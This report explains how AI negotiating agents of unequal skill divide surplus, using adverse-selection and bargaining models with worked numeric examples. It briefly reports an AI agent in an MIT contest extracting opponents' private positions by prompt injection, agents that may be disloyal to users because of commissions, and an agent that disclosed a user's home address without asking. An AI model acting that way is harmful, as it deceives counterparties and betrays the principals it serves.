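# When AI agents of unequal capability negotiate on behalf of users

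## What changes when software bargains for both sides

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that works towards a goal with little supervision. It can read messages, look things up, write replies and, if its user allows, spend money. People and firms have begun to use agents to bargain over prices and contract terms. The other side is usually still a person, but when both sides use agents, the price depends partly on which agent bargains better, and agents can differ considerably in skill. Economists have studied a similar inequality for decades in financial markets, where fast, well-informed traders deal with slower, less informed ones.

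### One bicycle, several prices

A woman selling a used bicycle might tell her agent that she hopes for $90 and would rather keep the bicycle than take less than $40. A man who needs a bicycle to get to work might tell his own agent to find one for no more than $80. Her agent posts the bicycle at $90. His agent offers $35 and points to the worn tyres. Her agent comes down to $70, his goes up to $42, and after a few more messages they settle at $45. Neither the owner nor the buyer has read any of the exchange, and neither agent has disclosed its limit.

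The owner and the buyer are the principals, the people (or firms) for whom the agents bargain. Each program is a delegated agent, an AI system that its principal has authorised to make and accept offers. The $40 and the $80 are reservation prices, the worst prices at which each party would still rather trade than walk away. The owner's $90 is only a wish, because the owner would accept less. A reservation price depends on the party's alternatives. If a nearby shop sold a similar bicycle for $60, the buyer's limit would drop to $60.

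The surplus is the gap between the two reservation prices, here $40, and a deal divides it between the buyer and the seller. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*, so their gains total $40 at any price.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $45 | $5 | $35 | $40 |
| Sale at $75 | $35 | $5 | $40 |
| Sale at $85 | $45 | −$5 | $40 |
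| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A seller's agent skilled enough to raise the price from $45 to $75 moves $30 from the buyer to the seller without creating any value. An agent does create value when it closes a sale that a less skilled one would have lost. The buyer has trouble telling whether his agent did well. If he pays $75, he has spent $5 less than his limit, but he can't tell from the price that he could have paid $45.

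The spread of prices in the example is realistic. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial among the company's own staff in which the same broken folding bike sold for $38 when a weaker model was selling it and $65 when a stronger one was.

### What a better agent is better at

A capability gap is the difference in bargaining performance between two agents that have the same task and the same instructions. The instructions must be the same because a good agent with careless instructions can do worse than a poor agent with careful ones. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI agents bargain with one another as consumers and merchants. According to Stanford HAI's account of that work, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than buyers in an even match, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14%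 of their profit. The 2% is easy to underrate because it is a share of the price, while the 14% is a share of profit. If a shop buys a phone for $900 and sells it for $1,000, 2% of the price is $20, which is a fifth of the shop's profit.

An agent can be more capable in some ways and not others. It may be better at inferring the other side's limit. A buyer who writes that he starts a new job on Monday has given a clue to his $80 limit, and a good seller's agent will notice. An agent may also know more about the goods and the market. In an interview for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026), the head of the car-buying service CarEdge described the usual imbalance between dealerships, which negotiate car sales every day, and most of their customers, who do so only occasionally. CarEdge tries to narrow it with data on what dealerships paid for their cars and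 how long similar cars sit unsold.

Deciding where to open, when to concede and when to stop is a separate skill, and it rests on simpler abilities. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for people who sell second-hand goods online. One part of the agent works out what price the buyer has just proposed, including from offers like "how about 20% off". Another chooses the next move after anticipating the buyer's reply, and a third writes the message. With a plain language model, 55% of the test conversations ended in a sale. Adding only the part that reads prices raised this to 68%, and the complete system reached 69%. The average sale price also rose, from about 5% to about 15% of the way between the seller's bottom price and the asking price, though this means even the complete system conceded most of the range. The exact figures deserve some caution because a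 language model judged when a sale had occurred and at what price, but most of the improvement came from keeping track of the buyer's offers.

Resisting manipulation is a separate skill from planning a negotiation. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a contest, led by MIT researchers, in which agents played more than 180,000 negotiations against each other. The overall winner prepared methodically before each one. Another high scorer got its opponents to reveal their private positions by prompt injection, which means planting text in a message so that the model receiving it treats the text as an instruction. An agent that plans its concessions well can still be tricked this way into revealing its user's limit early in the negotiation.

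Speed, in everyday bargaining, is mostly a matter of being there. Individual sellers lose sales because they are asleep or at work when a buyer writes, as Kong and colleagues point out, and an agent can also talk to ten sellers at once. (In financial markets the relevant differences can be far smaller than a second.)

Finally, an agent has to understand its own principal, which has nothing to do with the opponent. One participant in the Anthropic trial ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In a costlier example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to $900. Stronger models make fewer such gross errors. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party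 in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest tier in none. Any remaining gap between two good agents would therefore show mainly in how they divide the surplus, where it is harder to see.

An agent may also be able to get a better price but not try. If a buyer's agent pays $75, the buyer cannot tell from the price whether the seller's agent outplayed it or whether it was disloyal because the marketplace gives its maker a percentage of every sale. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes the same problem with shopping assistants, where the shopper receives a short list and cannot know whether the order reflects quality or what a seller paid for its place. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a provider that charges sellers for a listing or favours its own goods may violate American antitrust and consumer protection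 law.

Weak agents and disloyal agents need different remedies. A better model helps the user of a weak agent, but it may not help the user of a disloyal one and might make the disloyalty harder to detect. A legal duty of loyalty would not make an honest agent a better negotiator. CarEdge charges the buyer a flat fee in advance and takes no commission from dealerships, which removes one motive for disloyalty but doesn't show how well its software negotiates.

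### Private value, common value and the vocabulary of finance

How an agent's knowledge affects a deal depends on what the knowledge is about. The man in the example needs a bicycle to get to work, so the bicycle has a private value to him. A private value is what something is worth to one party for reasons such as taste or need. If the seller's agent learns of his need, the man may pay $75 instead of $45, but he still gains from the deal.

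Now suppose the frame has a hairline crack that the owner knows about and the buyer does not. The crack makes the bicycle worth less to anyone who rides it, so it lowers the bicycle's common value, the worth that is the same for everyone but better known to some. The buyer set his limit of $80 assuming the bicycle was sound. If the cracked one is worth $20 to him, then even the price of $45, which seemed like a good deal, leaves him $25 worse off than if he had not bought it. To avoid the loss, he needed to know about the crack or be suspicious of a seller so ready to lower the price; skill at haggling would not have been enough.

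Most goods have both kinds of value. A company's share has mostly common value, since its future price will be the same for whoever holds it, and much of the economics of financial markets concerns traders who know more about that price than others do. Whether its lessons apply to a bicycle or a supply contract depends a good deal on how much of the bargaining is about common value, such as whether the bicycle has cracks, and how much is about private value, such as the buyer's need to get to work.

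In those markets, an order is a customer's instruction to buy or sell a certain amount of something, such as 100 shares of a company. The customer may attach a limit, such as "no more than $10.05 each", which amounts to a written reservation price. A broker acts for the customer, much as a delegated agent does, by taking the order and arranging for someone to fill it. Often a market maker fills it. A market maker is a firm that quotes prices at which it will buy and sell on its own account, and in markets without an exchange it is usually called a dealer. If a market maker buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.04, the four-cent difference is the spread. An investor who bought 100 shares from it and immediately sold them back at those prices would lose $4.

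In the bicycle sale, each side has something like a broker, but no market maker stands ready to buy or sell that particular bicycle at a posted price. The two agents therefore have no quote to start from.

### Where agents bargain in late 2026

Large companies' purchasing departments were early users of AI negotiators. Pactum sells software that negotiates with suppliers, and Walmart is its best-known customer. Fortune (2021) reported that small contracts came first because each is worth too little to occupy a human negotiator, though together they add up to a great deal of money. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, by about 2023 Pactum was reporting talks with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once and an average saving of 3%, and roughly three quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person. Walmart now uses Pactum at scale to negotiate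 payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026), and PYMNTS reports that Maersk and Vodafone also use AI negotiators that conclude binding contracts. The average saving doesn't show whether suppliers lost that money or whether it came from contracts that suit both sides better, such as a discount in return for earlier payment.

The main example in second-hand sales is Xianyu, which Alibaba Group's *China's leading idle goods marketplace and lifestyle community* calls the country's largest consumer-to-consumer marketplace of its kind. Thousands of individual sellers there tried the FishBargain agent in live use.

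Car buyers in the United States can hire CarEdge's AI Negotiator, now in beta, for $49.99 per search. The company's head told Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) that each agent gets its own email address and phone number and contacts dealerships without revealing who the customer is. The buyer can approve every message or let the agent run on autopilot, which is the only mode that comes close to full delegation. CarEdge is also building software links to let agents query a dealership's stock and prices directly, without a salesperson.

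Shopping assistants reach far more people but mostly bargain less. OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon offer assistants that find goods and complete the purchase. Many such systems still ask the user to confirm, partly because of contract law, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Under a model law in force in 49 American states, software can probably bind its user to a contract that no human has reviewed, even when the other party also uses software. But the user may be able to escape the contract if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error.

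Meta advertises that its personal agent, Muse, can negotiate for its user, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse launched in September 2026 with a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month. People in the United States and Canada created more than 10 million Muse agents in the first month and a half. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston whose agent cancelled one subscription by phone and bargained down another, saving him about $500 a year. Another user's agent gave his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without asking him. Sellers are also preparing for shopping agents. In October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced a gateway and terms for agents that shop for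 customers.

All these negotiating products work for one side, and the other side is usually a person, such as a supplier, a buyer on Xianyu or a car salesman. Bargaining between two delegated agents still happens mainly in trials. Anthropic's marketplace was a trial with real goods that ran for one week. The MIT contest and the experiments of Zhu and colleagues and of Liang and Xu used invented deals, and Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulates trade between customer and business agents using synthetic data. In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) still described two agents haggling over a used bicycle in October 2026 as something that may come soon, and reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms before sending its own agents into such negotiations.

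There is still time to ask who will gain from a capability gap between agents, and how much, before the gap becomes established in millions of ordinary purchases. Financial markets have long had unequal traders and have developed safeguards in response, including duties on brokers and public prices that customers can check a deal against. It is unclear which of these safeguards would still work for an ordinary purchase such as a bicycle.

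## The case that a weaker agent loses as an uninformed trader loses

In financial markets, a trader who knows what a share is worth buys only when the price is too low and sells only when it is too high, so whoever takes the other side loses on average. Economists call this loss adverse selection. A weak agent could lose to a strong one in the same way, if the strong agent works out what the goods are worth and agrees only to deals that favour its own principal. Three models published between 1970 and 1985 describe the mechanism precisely enough to calculate the loss and identify who bears it, which is not always the person who dealt with the better-informed side.

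### Why the good cars leave

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, set out to explain why a car loses so much of its price soon after leaving the showroom. An owner gradually learns whether a car is good or a "lemon". Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on sale. An owner who can't get what a good car is worth keeps it. The average quality then falls, buyers lower their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw as well.

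Akerlof's numerical example, restated in dollars, shows that this can stop trade entirely. Suppose that used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value in that range equally common. Each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But if buyers offer $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so $1,000 is too much. If buyers offer $750 instead, more owners drop out, and the average car on sale is worth only $562.50 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average car on sale is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, so no trade takes place.

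If owners knew as little as buyers, every car could sell for somewhere between $1,000 and $1,500, and each sale would create $500 of value on average. The owners' extra knowledge destroys that gain, including the owners' share. Charging a different price may not help. In another of Akerlof's examples, medical insurance for people over 65, a higher premium drives away the healthiest applicants and leaves the insurer with a costlier group.

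Knowledge of quality can also help such a market work. Akerlof noted that a merchant who can tell good cars from bad and guarantee them may earn up to the full difference between how much owners and buyers value a car. A strong agent whose principal could vouch for the goods would create value in the same way.

### How a market maker charges for what it does not know

A market maker in shares faces the same problem as the car buyer, but it also trades with people who have no special information. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early statement of the idea, published under the name Bagehot in 1971. To survive, a market maker must gain more from customers who trade because they need to than it loses to customers who trade because they know something.

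Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out the prices this implies. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $110 or $90 with equal probability, so its expected value given public information is $100. (Their own example used $11 and $1.) Customers come to the market maker one at a time, and each may buy one share, sell one or leave. A fraction *m* of them are informed, meaning they know the true value. The rest are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons unrelated to its true value, such as investing a bonus or paying a bill. The market maker knows *m* but can't tell which customers are informed, and competition from other market makers holds its average profit at zero.

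Call the market maker's selling price *A*. An informed customer buys only if the share is worth $110, which happens half the time, and the market maker then loses 110 − *A*. An uninformed customer also buys half the time, whatever the share is worth, and the market maker then gains *A* − 100 on average. It breaks even when

½ × *m* × (110 − *A*) = ½ × (1 − *m*) × (*A* − 100).

Solving for *A* gives a selling price of 100 + 10*m*. The same reasoning about customers who sell gives a buying price of 100 − 10*m*, so the spread is 20*m*. In this model the market maker has no costs and makes no profit, so the spread exists only because some customers know more than it does.

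If a fifth of the customers are informed, the market maker sells at $102 and buys at $98. An uninformed buyer pays $102 for something worth $100 on average and loses $2. An informed buyer pays $102 for something worth $110 and gains $8. Out of 100 customers, the 80 uninformed lose $160 in total and the 20 informed gain $160.

| Share of customers informed | Selling price | Buying price | Loss per uninformed trade | Gain per informed trade | Total moved per 100 trades |
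|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100.50 | $99.50 | $0.50 | $9.50 | $47.50 |
| 20% | $102 | $98 | $2 | $8 | $160 |
| 50% | $105 | $95 | $5 | $5 | $250 |
| 80% | $108 | $92 | $8 | $2 | $160 |

Uninformed traders lose money to informed ones through the market maker, without trading with them directly. *Components of the bid/ask spread* (Glosten and Harris, 1988) explains that the market maker widens its spread to recover from uninformed traders what it loses to informed ones.

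Informed customers' advantage shrinks as they trade. After a customer buys at $102, the market maker raises its estimate of the chance that the share is worth $110 from 50% to 60%, because informed customers buy only if it is worth that much. It then offers to sell at about $103.85 and buy at $100. With enough trades, the price approaches the true value and the spread shrinks towards zero. Glosten and Milgrom calculated that doubling the proportion of informed customers from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the initial spread, but cuts the number of trades needed to reveal nearly all the information to about a quarter.

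This works only while uninformed customers keep trading. Some will leave if the spread is too wide, and the market maker must then widen it further to recover its losses from those who remain. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, 30% of traders were informed and the market maker could not break even at any selling price. Such a market tends to stay closed, because without trades nobody learns what the informed customers know. Glosten and Milgrom recognised this as Akerlof's problem in another setting.

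### How an informed trader hides

Each customer in that model trades a single share. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, asked how much an informed trader should buy or sell when a large order would give the information away. The simplest version has one round of trading and uses these quantities:

- *v* is the share's true value. It is normally distributed (the familiar bell curve) around a public estimate p₀, with standard deviation sᵥ. Only the informed trader sees *v*, so sᵥ measures how much that trader typically knows beyond what is public.
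- *u* is the number of shares that uninformed traders buy, after subtracting the number they sell. It is random, with mean zero and standard deviation sᵤ.
- *x* is the number of shares the informed trader buys, which is negative if the trader sells.

Market makers see only the total, *x* + *u*. They compete with one another, so they set the price at their best estimate of *v* given that total.

Suppose they raise the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying, so that the price is p₀ + λ(*x* + *u*). This λ is the price impact in Kyle's model. An informed trader who buys *x* shares expects to earn (*v* − p₀ − λ*x*) × *x*, which is largest when *x* = (*v* − p₀)/(2λ). The trader stops buying well before the expected price reaches *v*, because each extra share raises the price of all the others.

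Market makers can anticipate this. If the informed trader buys β shares for every dollar by which the public estimate is too low, then the best estimate of *v* rises with each share of net buying by βsᵥ²/(β²sᵥ² + sᵤ²). That amount must equal λ, and the informed trader's own calculation requires β to equal 1/(2λ). The only positive solution is

λ = sᵥ/(2sᵤ).

The informed trader's expected profit is then sᵥsᵤ/2, and market makers break even. The uninformed traders lose λsᵤ² = sᵥsᵤ/2 on average, because their own buying raises the price they pay and their selling lowers the price they receive.

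Suppose a share has a public estimate of $100, an sᵥ of $10 and an sᵤ of 1,000 shares. The price impact is half a cent per share, so net buying of 1,000 shares raises the price by $5. If the true value is $110, the informed trader buys 1,000 shares. If the uninformed traders sell a net 1,000 shares, the orders cancel, the price stays at $100 and the informed trader makes $10,000 at their expense. If they buy a net 1,000 shares, the price rises to $110 and the informed trader makes nothing. Over many such rounds, the informed trader makes an average of $5,000 a round and the uninformed traders lose the same amount.

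Kyle called the uninformed orders "camouflage". If their volume doubles, the informed trader doubles the size of each order, prices behave as before and the trader's profit doubles. Without uninformed orders, the informed trader would earn nothing, because the market makers would know that every order came from the informed trader.

### From traders to delegated agents

Informed traders in these models know something that others don't, whereas two delegated agents may have the same documents and differ only in skill. Glosten and Milgrom's model allows for this, because its informed traders may be people "particularly skillful in processing public information". If two agents read the same listing, photographs and repair records for a used car, and only one works out that the car has been in a flood, that agent is informed in the sense the model requires.

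*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) supports this step with an experiment in which groups of three AI agents traded a security that paid 1 or 0, depending on the answer to a question. Each agent received part of the information needed to answer and had to infer the rest from how the others' trades moved the price. Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight language models and compared profits with each model's score on an index of general capability. An agent's profit rose by 14.08, in the experiment's currency, for each point of its own score, and fell by 11.02 for each point of its group's average. Since that average includes the agent itself, an agent that scored one point higher earned about 10.4 more against the same two rivals. If both rivals scored one point higher instead, it earned about 7.3 less.

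General capability thus worked much like private information in models of trading. The estimate is less reliable than the number of markets suggests, because eight of the twelve teams used the same AI model for all three traders. Only the other four provide evidence on what happens when a strong agent trades against weaker ones. An automatic formula also replaced the market maker, so the experiment could not test whether a market maker would widen the spread to protect itself.

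Others have drawn parts of this parallel. Aldridge (2026) comes closest in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of trading rules from early auctions to AI agents. Aldridge takes two ideas from Glosten and Milgrom and from Kyle and finds both in marketplaces for agents. The first is that whoever stands ready to trade bears the adverse selection, and the second is that prices depend on who knows what. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that differences in capability could directly worsen the weaker party's results in negotiations, and Zhu and colleagues warned of systematic losses for users of weaker models, but neither derives the loss from a model of trading. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) apply adverse selection to the hiring of agents, where the person hiring can't observe how good an agent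 is.

None of these works treats the stronger of two bargaining agents as the informed trader and the weaker as the uninformed one. This report reconstructs that comparison from the original models, along with the correspondences in the table and the predictions that follow from them.

| In the models | In bargaining between agents |
|---|---|
| Informed trader | A principal whose strong agent can judge what the goods are worth |
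| Uninformed trader | A principal with a weak agent and a reason to trade anyway, such as needing a bicycle |
| Market maker | Anyone who offers a price to many others without knowing which of them have strong agents |
| Share of informed customers, *m* | Share of those others who have strong agents |
| Size of the possible surprise ($10, or sᵥ) | How far the goods' common value may differ from what a weak agent expects |
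| Spread | How much a cautious agent lowers its offers or raises its asking prices |
| Volume of uninformed orders, sᵤ | How much principals with weak agents trade |

Suppose a phone refurbisher's agent offers one price for a common used model. Half of these phones are worth $110 and half are worth $90, depending on internal wear. Of 60 owners, 40 have weak agents that can't tell which kind of phone they have, and these owners sell because they want the cash. The other 20 have strong agents that can tell from the phone's battery records. Of these, the ten owners with $90 phones sell them, and the ten with $110 phones keep them.

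The company breaks even by offering $98. It gains an average of $2 on each of the 40 phones and loses $8 on each of the ten, so $80 in gains offsets $80 in losses. The earlier formula gives a lower price for the same share of informed customers because it assumes that half of the uninformed ones come to buy. The 40 owners with weak agents therefore receive, on average, $2 less than their phones are worth. They have not bargained with a strong agent, and a better haggler could not have recovered the $2 because the company is only breaking even.

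A person buying a single bicycle can't recover a loss on other deals, so that case is closer to Akerlof's. In the earlier example, the buyer would pay up to $80 for a sound bicycle and $20 for one with a cracked frame, and the owner of a sound one would not sell for less than $40. If one bicycle in four has a crack that the buyer's agent can't detect, the average bicycle is worth $65 to him, and at $45 he still comes out ahead on average. Once more than two in three are cracked, the average is worth less than $40. Any offer that would persuade the owner of a sound bicycle is then too high, and the buyer does better to stay out of the market. His need for a bicycle, a private value, keeps the market open until that point.

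### What should happen if the parallel holds

Having the weaker agent should cost a user more when there is more to find out about the goods. Each uninformed trade in Glosten and Milgrom's model costs *m* times the $10 by which the share's value may differ from the public estimate, and in Kyle's model the total loss is proportional to sᵥ. A capability gap should therefore cost little on a new phone in a sealed box and a lot on a used car. Researchers could test this by keeping the same two agents and changing only how much the listing reveals.

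As strong agents become more common, each weak agent should lose more per deal, including in deals with other weak agents, while the advantage of owning a strong agent should shrink. In the table of prices, the gain per informed trade falls from $9.50 to $2 as the informed share rises from 5% to 80%. Galanis's finding that profits fell when rivals improved fits this pattern.

*The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) complicates the prediction. In its simulation, market makers learned what prices to quote through repeated trading. Informed orders hurt them most when few traders were informed, and their profits tended to rise as the proportion of informed traders grew, because informed trading brought prices closer to the true value. The simulation measured market makers' profits, not uninformed customers' losses. The result also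 depended on many people trading the same thing at prices everyone could see. The price of one used bicycle reveals little about cracks in the next, so the prediction may hold better for bicycles than for company shares.

Weak agents that know their position should also bargain differently. They should offer less, ask for more and sometimes refuse to deal, and the owners of the best goods should be the first to leave. A study that recorded only the prices of completed deals would miss the part of the loss that comes from deals that don't happen. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers some early evidence from a bargaining test between a purchaser agent and a supplier agent. It reports that a large difference in information led to exploitation, while a moderate one could lead to market failure. This doesn't fit neatly with Glosten and Milgrom's model, which would put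 the market failure at the larger difference. The results may differ from the model because the purchaser kept trading when it should have withdrawn.

Strong agents, for their part, should try to pass for ordinary ones. In Kyle's model the informed trader's profit grows with the volume of uninformed orders, so a strong agent gains most where many weak ones are trading and nobody can tell them apart. It would do well to buy in ordinary quantities and to avoid showing how much it has worked out. (Whether a weak agent gains or loses by being recognisable is a separate question.)

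An informed trader needs some skill to pass for an uninformed one. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, placed language models in Kyle's market as informed traders. GPT-5.5 stayed close to the competitive equilibrium whether uninformed orders were scarce or plentiful. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did not adjust to the difference and traded far too heavily when there were few other orders to hide among. A weak agent may therefore waste good information.

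### Where the parallel may break

Who bears the loss from a capability gap depends on whether the party setting the price knows the gap exists. Glosten and Milgrom's market maker protects itself because it knows how many of its customers are informed. Suppose the phone company in the example had not thought about strong agents and had offered $100, the average value of a phone. It would have paid $5,000 for 50 phones worth $4,900. The weak sellers would have received a fair price, and the company would have borne the whole loss.

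People often fail to make this allowance. Economists study this with a game in which a buyer bids for a company that, like Akerlof's cars, is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller. Only the seller knows its value and accepts only bids that cover it, so an acceptance is evidence that the company's value is low. In one variant analysed in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), the rational bid was 3.00, a buyer who ignored this evidence would have bid 3.56, and participants bid even more. The same mistake can also make people bid too little. In another variant, the rational bid was 1.00, the mistaken bid was 0.81, and participants bid even less. The overbidding largely disappeared when participants saw a simplified version of the problem as a choice between lotteries, which suggests that they had not thought through what an acceptance would mean.

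At least one language model made a similar mistake. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) describes auctions in which GPT-4o agents bid for an item worth the same to all of them, with each agent relying on its own imperfect estimate of that value. The bidder who most overestimates the value tends to win, so a careful bidder offers less than its estimate. In every version of the auction where the winner paid its own bid, winners lost money on average. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may lower their bids enough to avoid this loss, but the weaker agent in a negotiation may well be an old or cheap model.

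The principal may be no better able to judge. Someone who can't observe how good different agents are can't know that their own is the weak one, so the work on AI agents as lemons is relevant to bargaining. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) tested how much people need to know about AI systems of hidden quality to choose well among them, and found that full disclosure solved the adverse selection. A principal told that the other side's agent was much stronger could at least set a more cautious limit.

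The models also assume competition between market makers, which much ordinary bargaining lacks. A single dealership or marketplace with no close rival can widen its margin beyond what it needs to cover its losses to informed customers, and people with weak agents would then lose more than the formulas predict. Glosten and Milgrom observed, however, that a market maker with some market power and a limit on its spread could accept losses on some trades and recover them on others, keeping open a market that would close under full competition.

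Traders in these models also can't talk to one another. They learn only from prices and orders, whereas an agent buying a bicycle can ask whether the frame has cracks and request a photograph. Microsoft found that customer and business agents in its simulated marketplace could reach reasonable outcomes by exchanging information that neither side had at the start. Such exchanges would narrow the gap in knowledge, but not the gap in capability, as long as the weaker agent asks the right questions and gets true answers.

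The most doubtful assumption is that the bargaining is about common value. When the stronger agent's advantage is that it knows the other side's limit, the models above no longer apply, and it isn't even certain that the knowledge helps. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over groceries and other cheap household goods, with only one agent in each pair knowing the other's reservation price. Standard theory predicts that the informed agent will take most of the surplus. With all five language models tested, it took only 28% to 42%, whether it was buying or selling. The uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of cases, while the informed ones made milder opening offers and conceded more. Knowing the other side's limit seems to have made agents too accommodating in these negotiations. Both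 agents in each pair ran on the same model, so the result concerns a gap in knowledge rather than capability.

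## The case that patience, alternatives and inference decide the split

Most of the deals that people now hand to agents involve one buyer and one seller, with no market maker between them. When an agent phones a company to bargain down a subscription, both sides know what the service is, and neither has to worry about a hidden defect. But the company doesn't know how much the customer would pay before cancelling, and the customer doesn't know how little the company would accept to keep him. Nobody haggles over such private values in Glosten and Milgrom's model or in Kyle's, because competition between market makers sets the price.

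Aldridge traces negotiation between agents back to dealer markets, where traders find prices by searching and bargaining. Bargaining theory deals directly with that setting, starting from the surplus and describing how two parties divide it and whether they trade at all. If it is the better guide, an agent's main advantage is understanding the other party's position, and knowledge of the goods matters less.

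### What waiting costs

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of how two parties divide a surplus. *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides (Osborne 2018), builds it up from simpler games. Suppose a seller and a buyer have a surplus of $1 to divide. If the seller makes a single offer that the buyer can only accept or refuse, she keeps the whole dollar, because refusing leaves him with nothing. If he can refuse and make one final counter-offer, he can take the whole dollar in the next round. But he values a dollar less if he has to wait for it. If a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents to him now, the seller has to offer him 90 cents at once and keeps 10.

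Rubinstein let the offers alternate without end. Let *x* be the share the seller keeps when she proposes, and *y* the share the buyer keeps when he proposes. Each offers the other exactly what waiting another round would be worth, so

1 − *x* = d₂*y* and 1 − *y* = d₁*x*,

where d₁ measures the seller's patience in the same way. If the seller proposes first, her share is therefore

*x* = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

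The buyer accepts the seller's first offer, so nobody waits, but how much each side would lose by waiting determines the split. With d₁ at 0.95 and d₂ at 0.90, the seller gets 69% of the surplus. With both at 0.90, she gets 53%, and her small lead comes only from moving first. In the bicycle sale, where the surplus is $40, those shares give prices of $67.59 and $61.05. If the first two values are swapped, so that the buyer is more patient, the price drops to $53.79 even though the seller's agent still makes the first offer.

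Agents can exchange offers in seconds, so waiting for another offer barely reduces a deal's value to either side. This removes the advantage of moving first but not the advantage of patience, because the split depends on how much each side loses by waiting relative to the other. With d₁ at 0.9995 and d₂ at 0.9990, the seller still gets 67%.

The formula has no term for skill. Two agents that can both do the calculation will divide the surplus according to their principals' patience, even if one is far better at everything else. A capability gap matters when an agent misjudges the other side's patience or reveals its own side's, as the buyer's agent would by mentioning that the buyer starts work on Monday. A principal can also tell an agent to act more patiently than the principal really is, which Liang and Xu treat as a separate choice.

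People don't follow the formula closely. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave participants unequal costs of delay and found that learning, fairness and rational calculation all influenced the results. Participants tended to refuse lopsided offers. Language models learn from human writing and may have picked up the same tendency, which would somewhat protect a weak agent's user.

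### When another offer helps

Suppose both sides are equally patient and would split the bicycle's $40 surplus evenly, at a price of $60. The buyer then finds a similar bicycle in a shop for $70. Osborne shows that if the buyer is free to decide when to walk away, the price stays at $60 rather than falling to $55, halfway between the seller's $40 and the buyer's new reservation price of $70. The buyer would gain $10 at the shop and gains $20 from the current deal, so the seller's agent can ignore any threat to leave. If the shop charged $50, the buyer would gain $30 there, and the seller's agent would have to match that price but would have no reason to go lower.

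The alternative matters more when the talks might collapse by accident, for instance because someone else buys the bicycle. The buyer would then have to buy from the shop. If each refusal carries a small risk of collapse, each side gets what it would have after a collapse plus half of the remaining surplus.

| Buyer's alternative | Price if he chooses when to leave | Price if talks may collapse by accident |
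|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $60 |
| Shop at $70 | $60 | $55 |
| Shop at $50 | $50 | $45 |

In a laboratory experiment, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (*An outside option experiment*, 1989) compared the conventional halfway rule with the prediction that an alternative is irrelevant unless the bargainer would actually take it. The second prediction performed well against the first. The result depends on timing, however. Osborne notes that if a party can also leave just after the other side refuses its offer, the theory no longer predicts a single outcome.

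A weak agent with a firm offer of $50 from another seller never has to pay more than $50, however strong its opponent, as long as it uses that offer. An agent that contacts ten sellers may therefore do more for its user than one that negotiates very well with a single seller.

### Good deals that fail

Rubinstein's bargainers know each other's limits. When limits are private, each side has a reason to misstate its own, and some deals that would benefit both sides fail. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple version in which the seller and the buyer each submit a sealed price. They trade at the midpoint of the two prices, but only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

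Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and neither knows the other's. In equilibrium the seller asks for $25 plus two-thirds of her limit, and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two-thirds of his. The bicycle's owner, whose limit is $40, asks $51.67. A buyer whose limit is $80 offers $61.67, and they trade at $56.67, halfway between the two. A buyer whose limit is $60 would offer only $48.33, and there would be no trade, although a price of $50 would have left each side $10 better off.

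Under these strategies, the two sides trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25, a quarter of the range. Only 56% of the worthwhile deals go through. The deals that fail are those with the smallest surplus, so the two sides still realise 84% of the possible total, an average of $14.06 per meeting out of $16.67.

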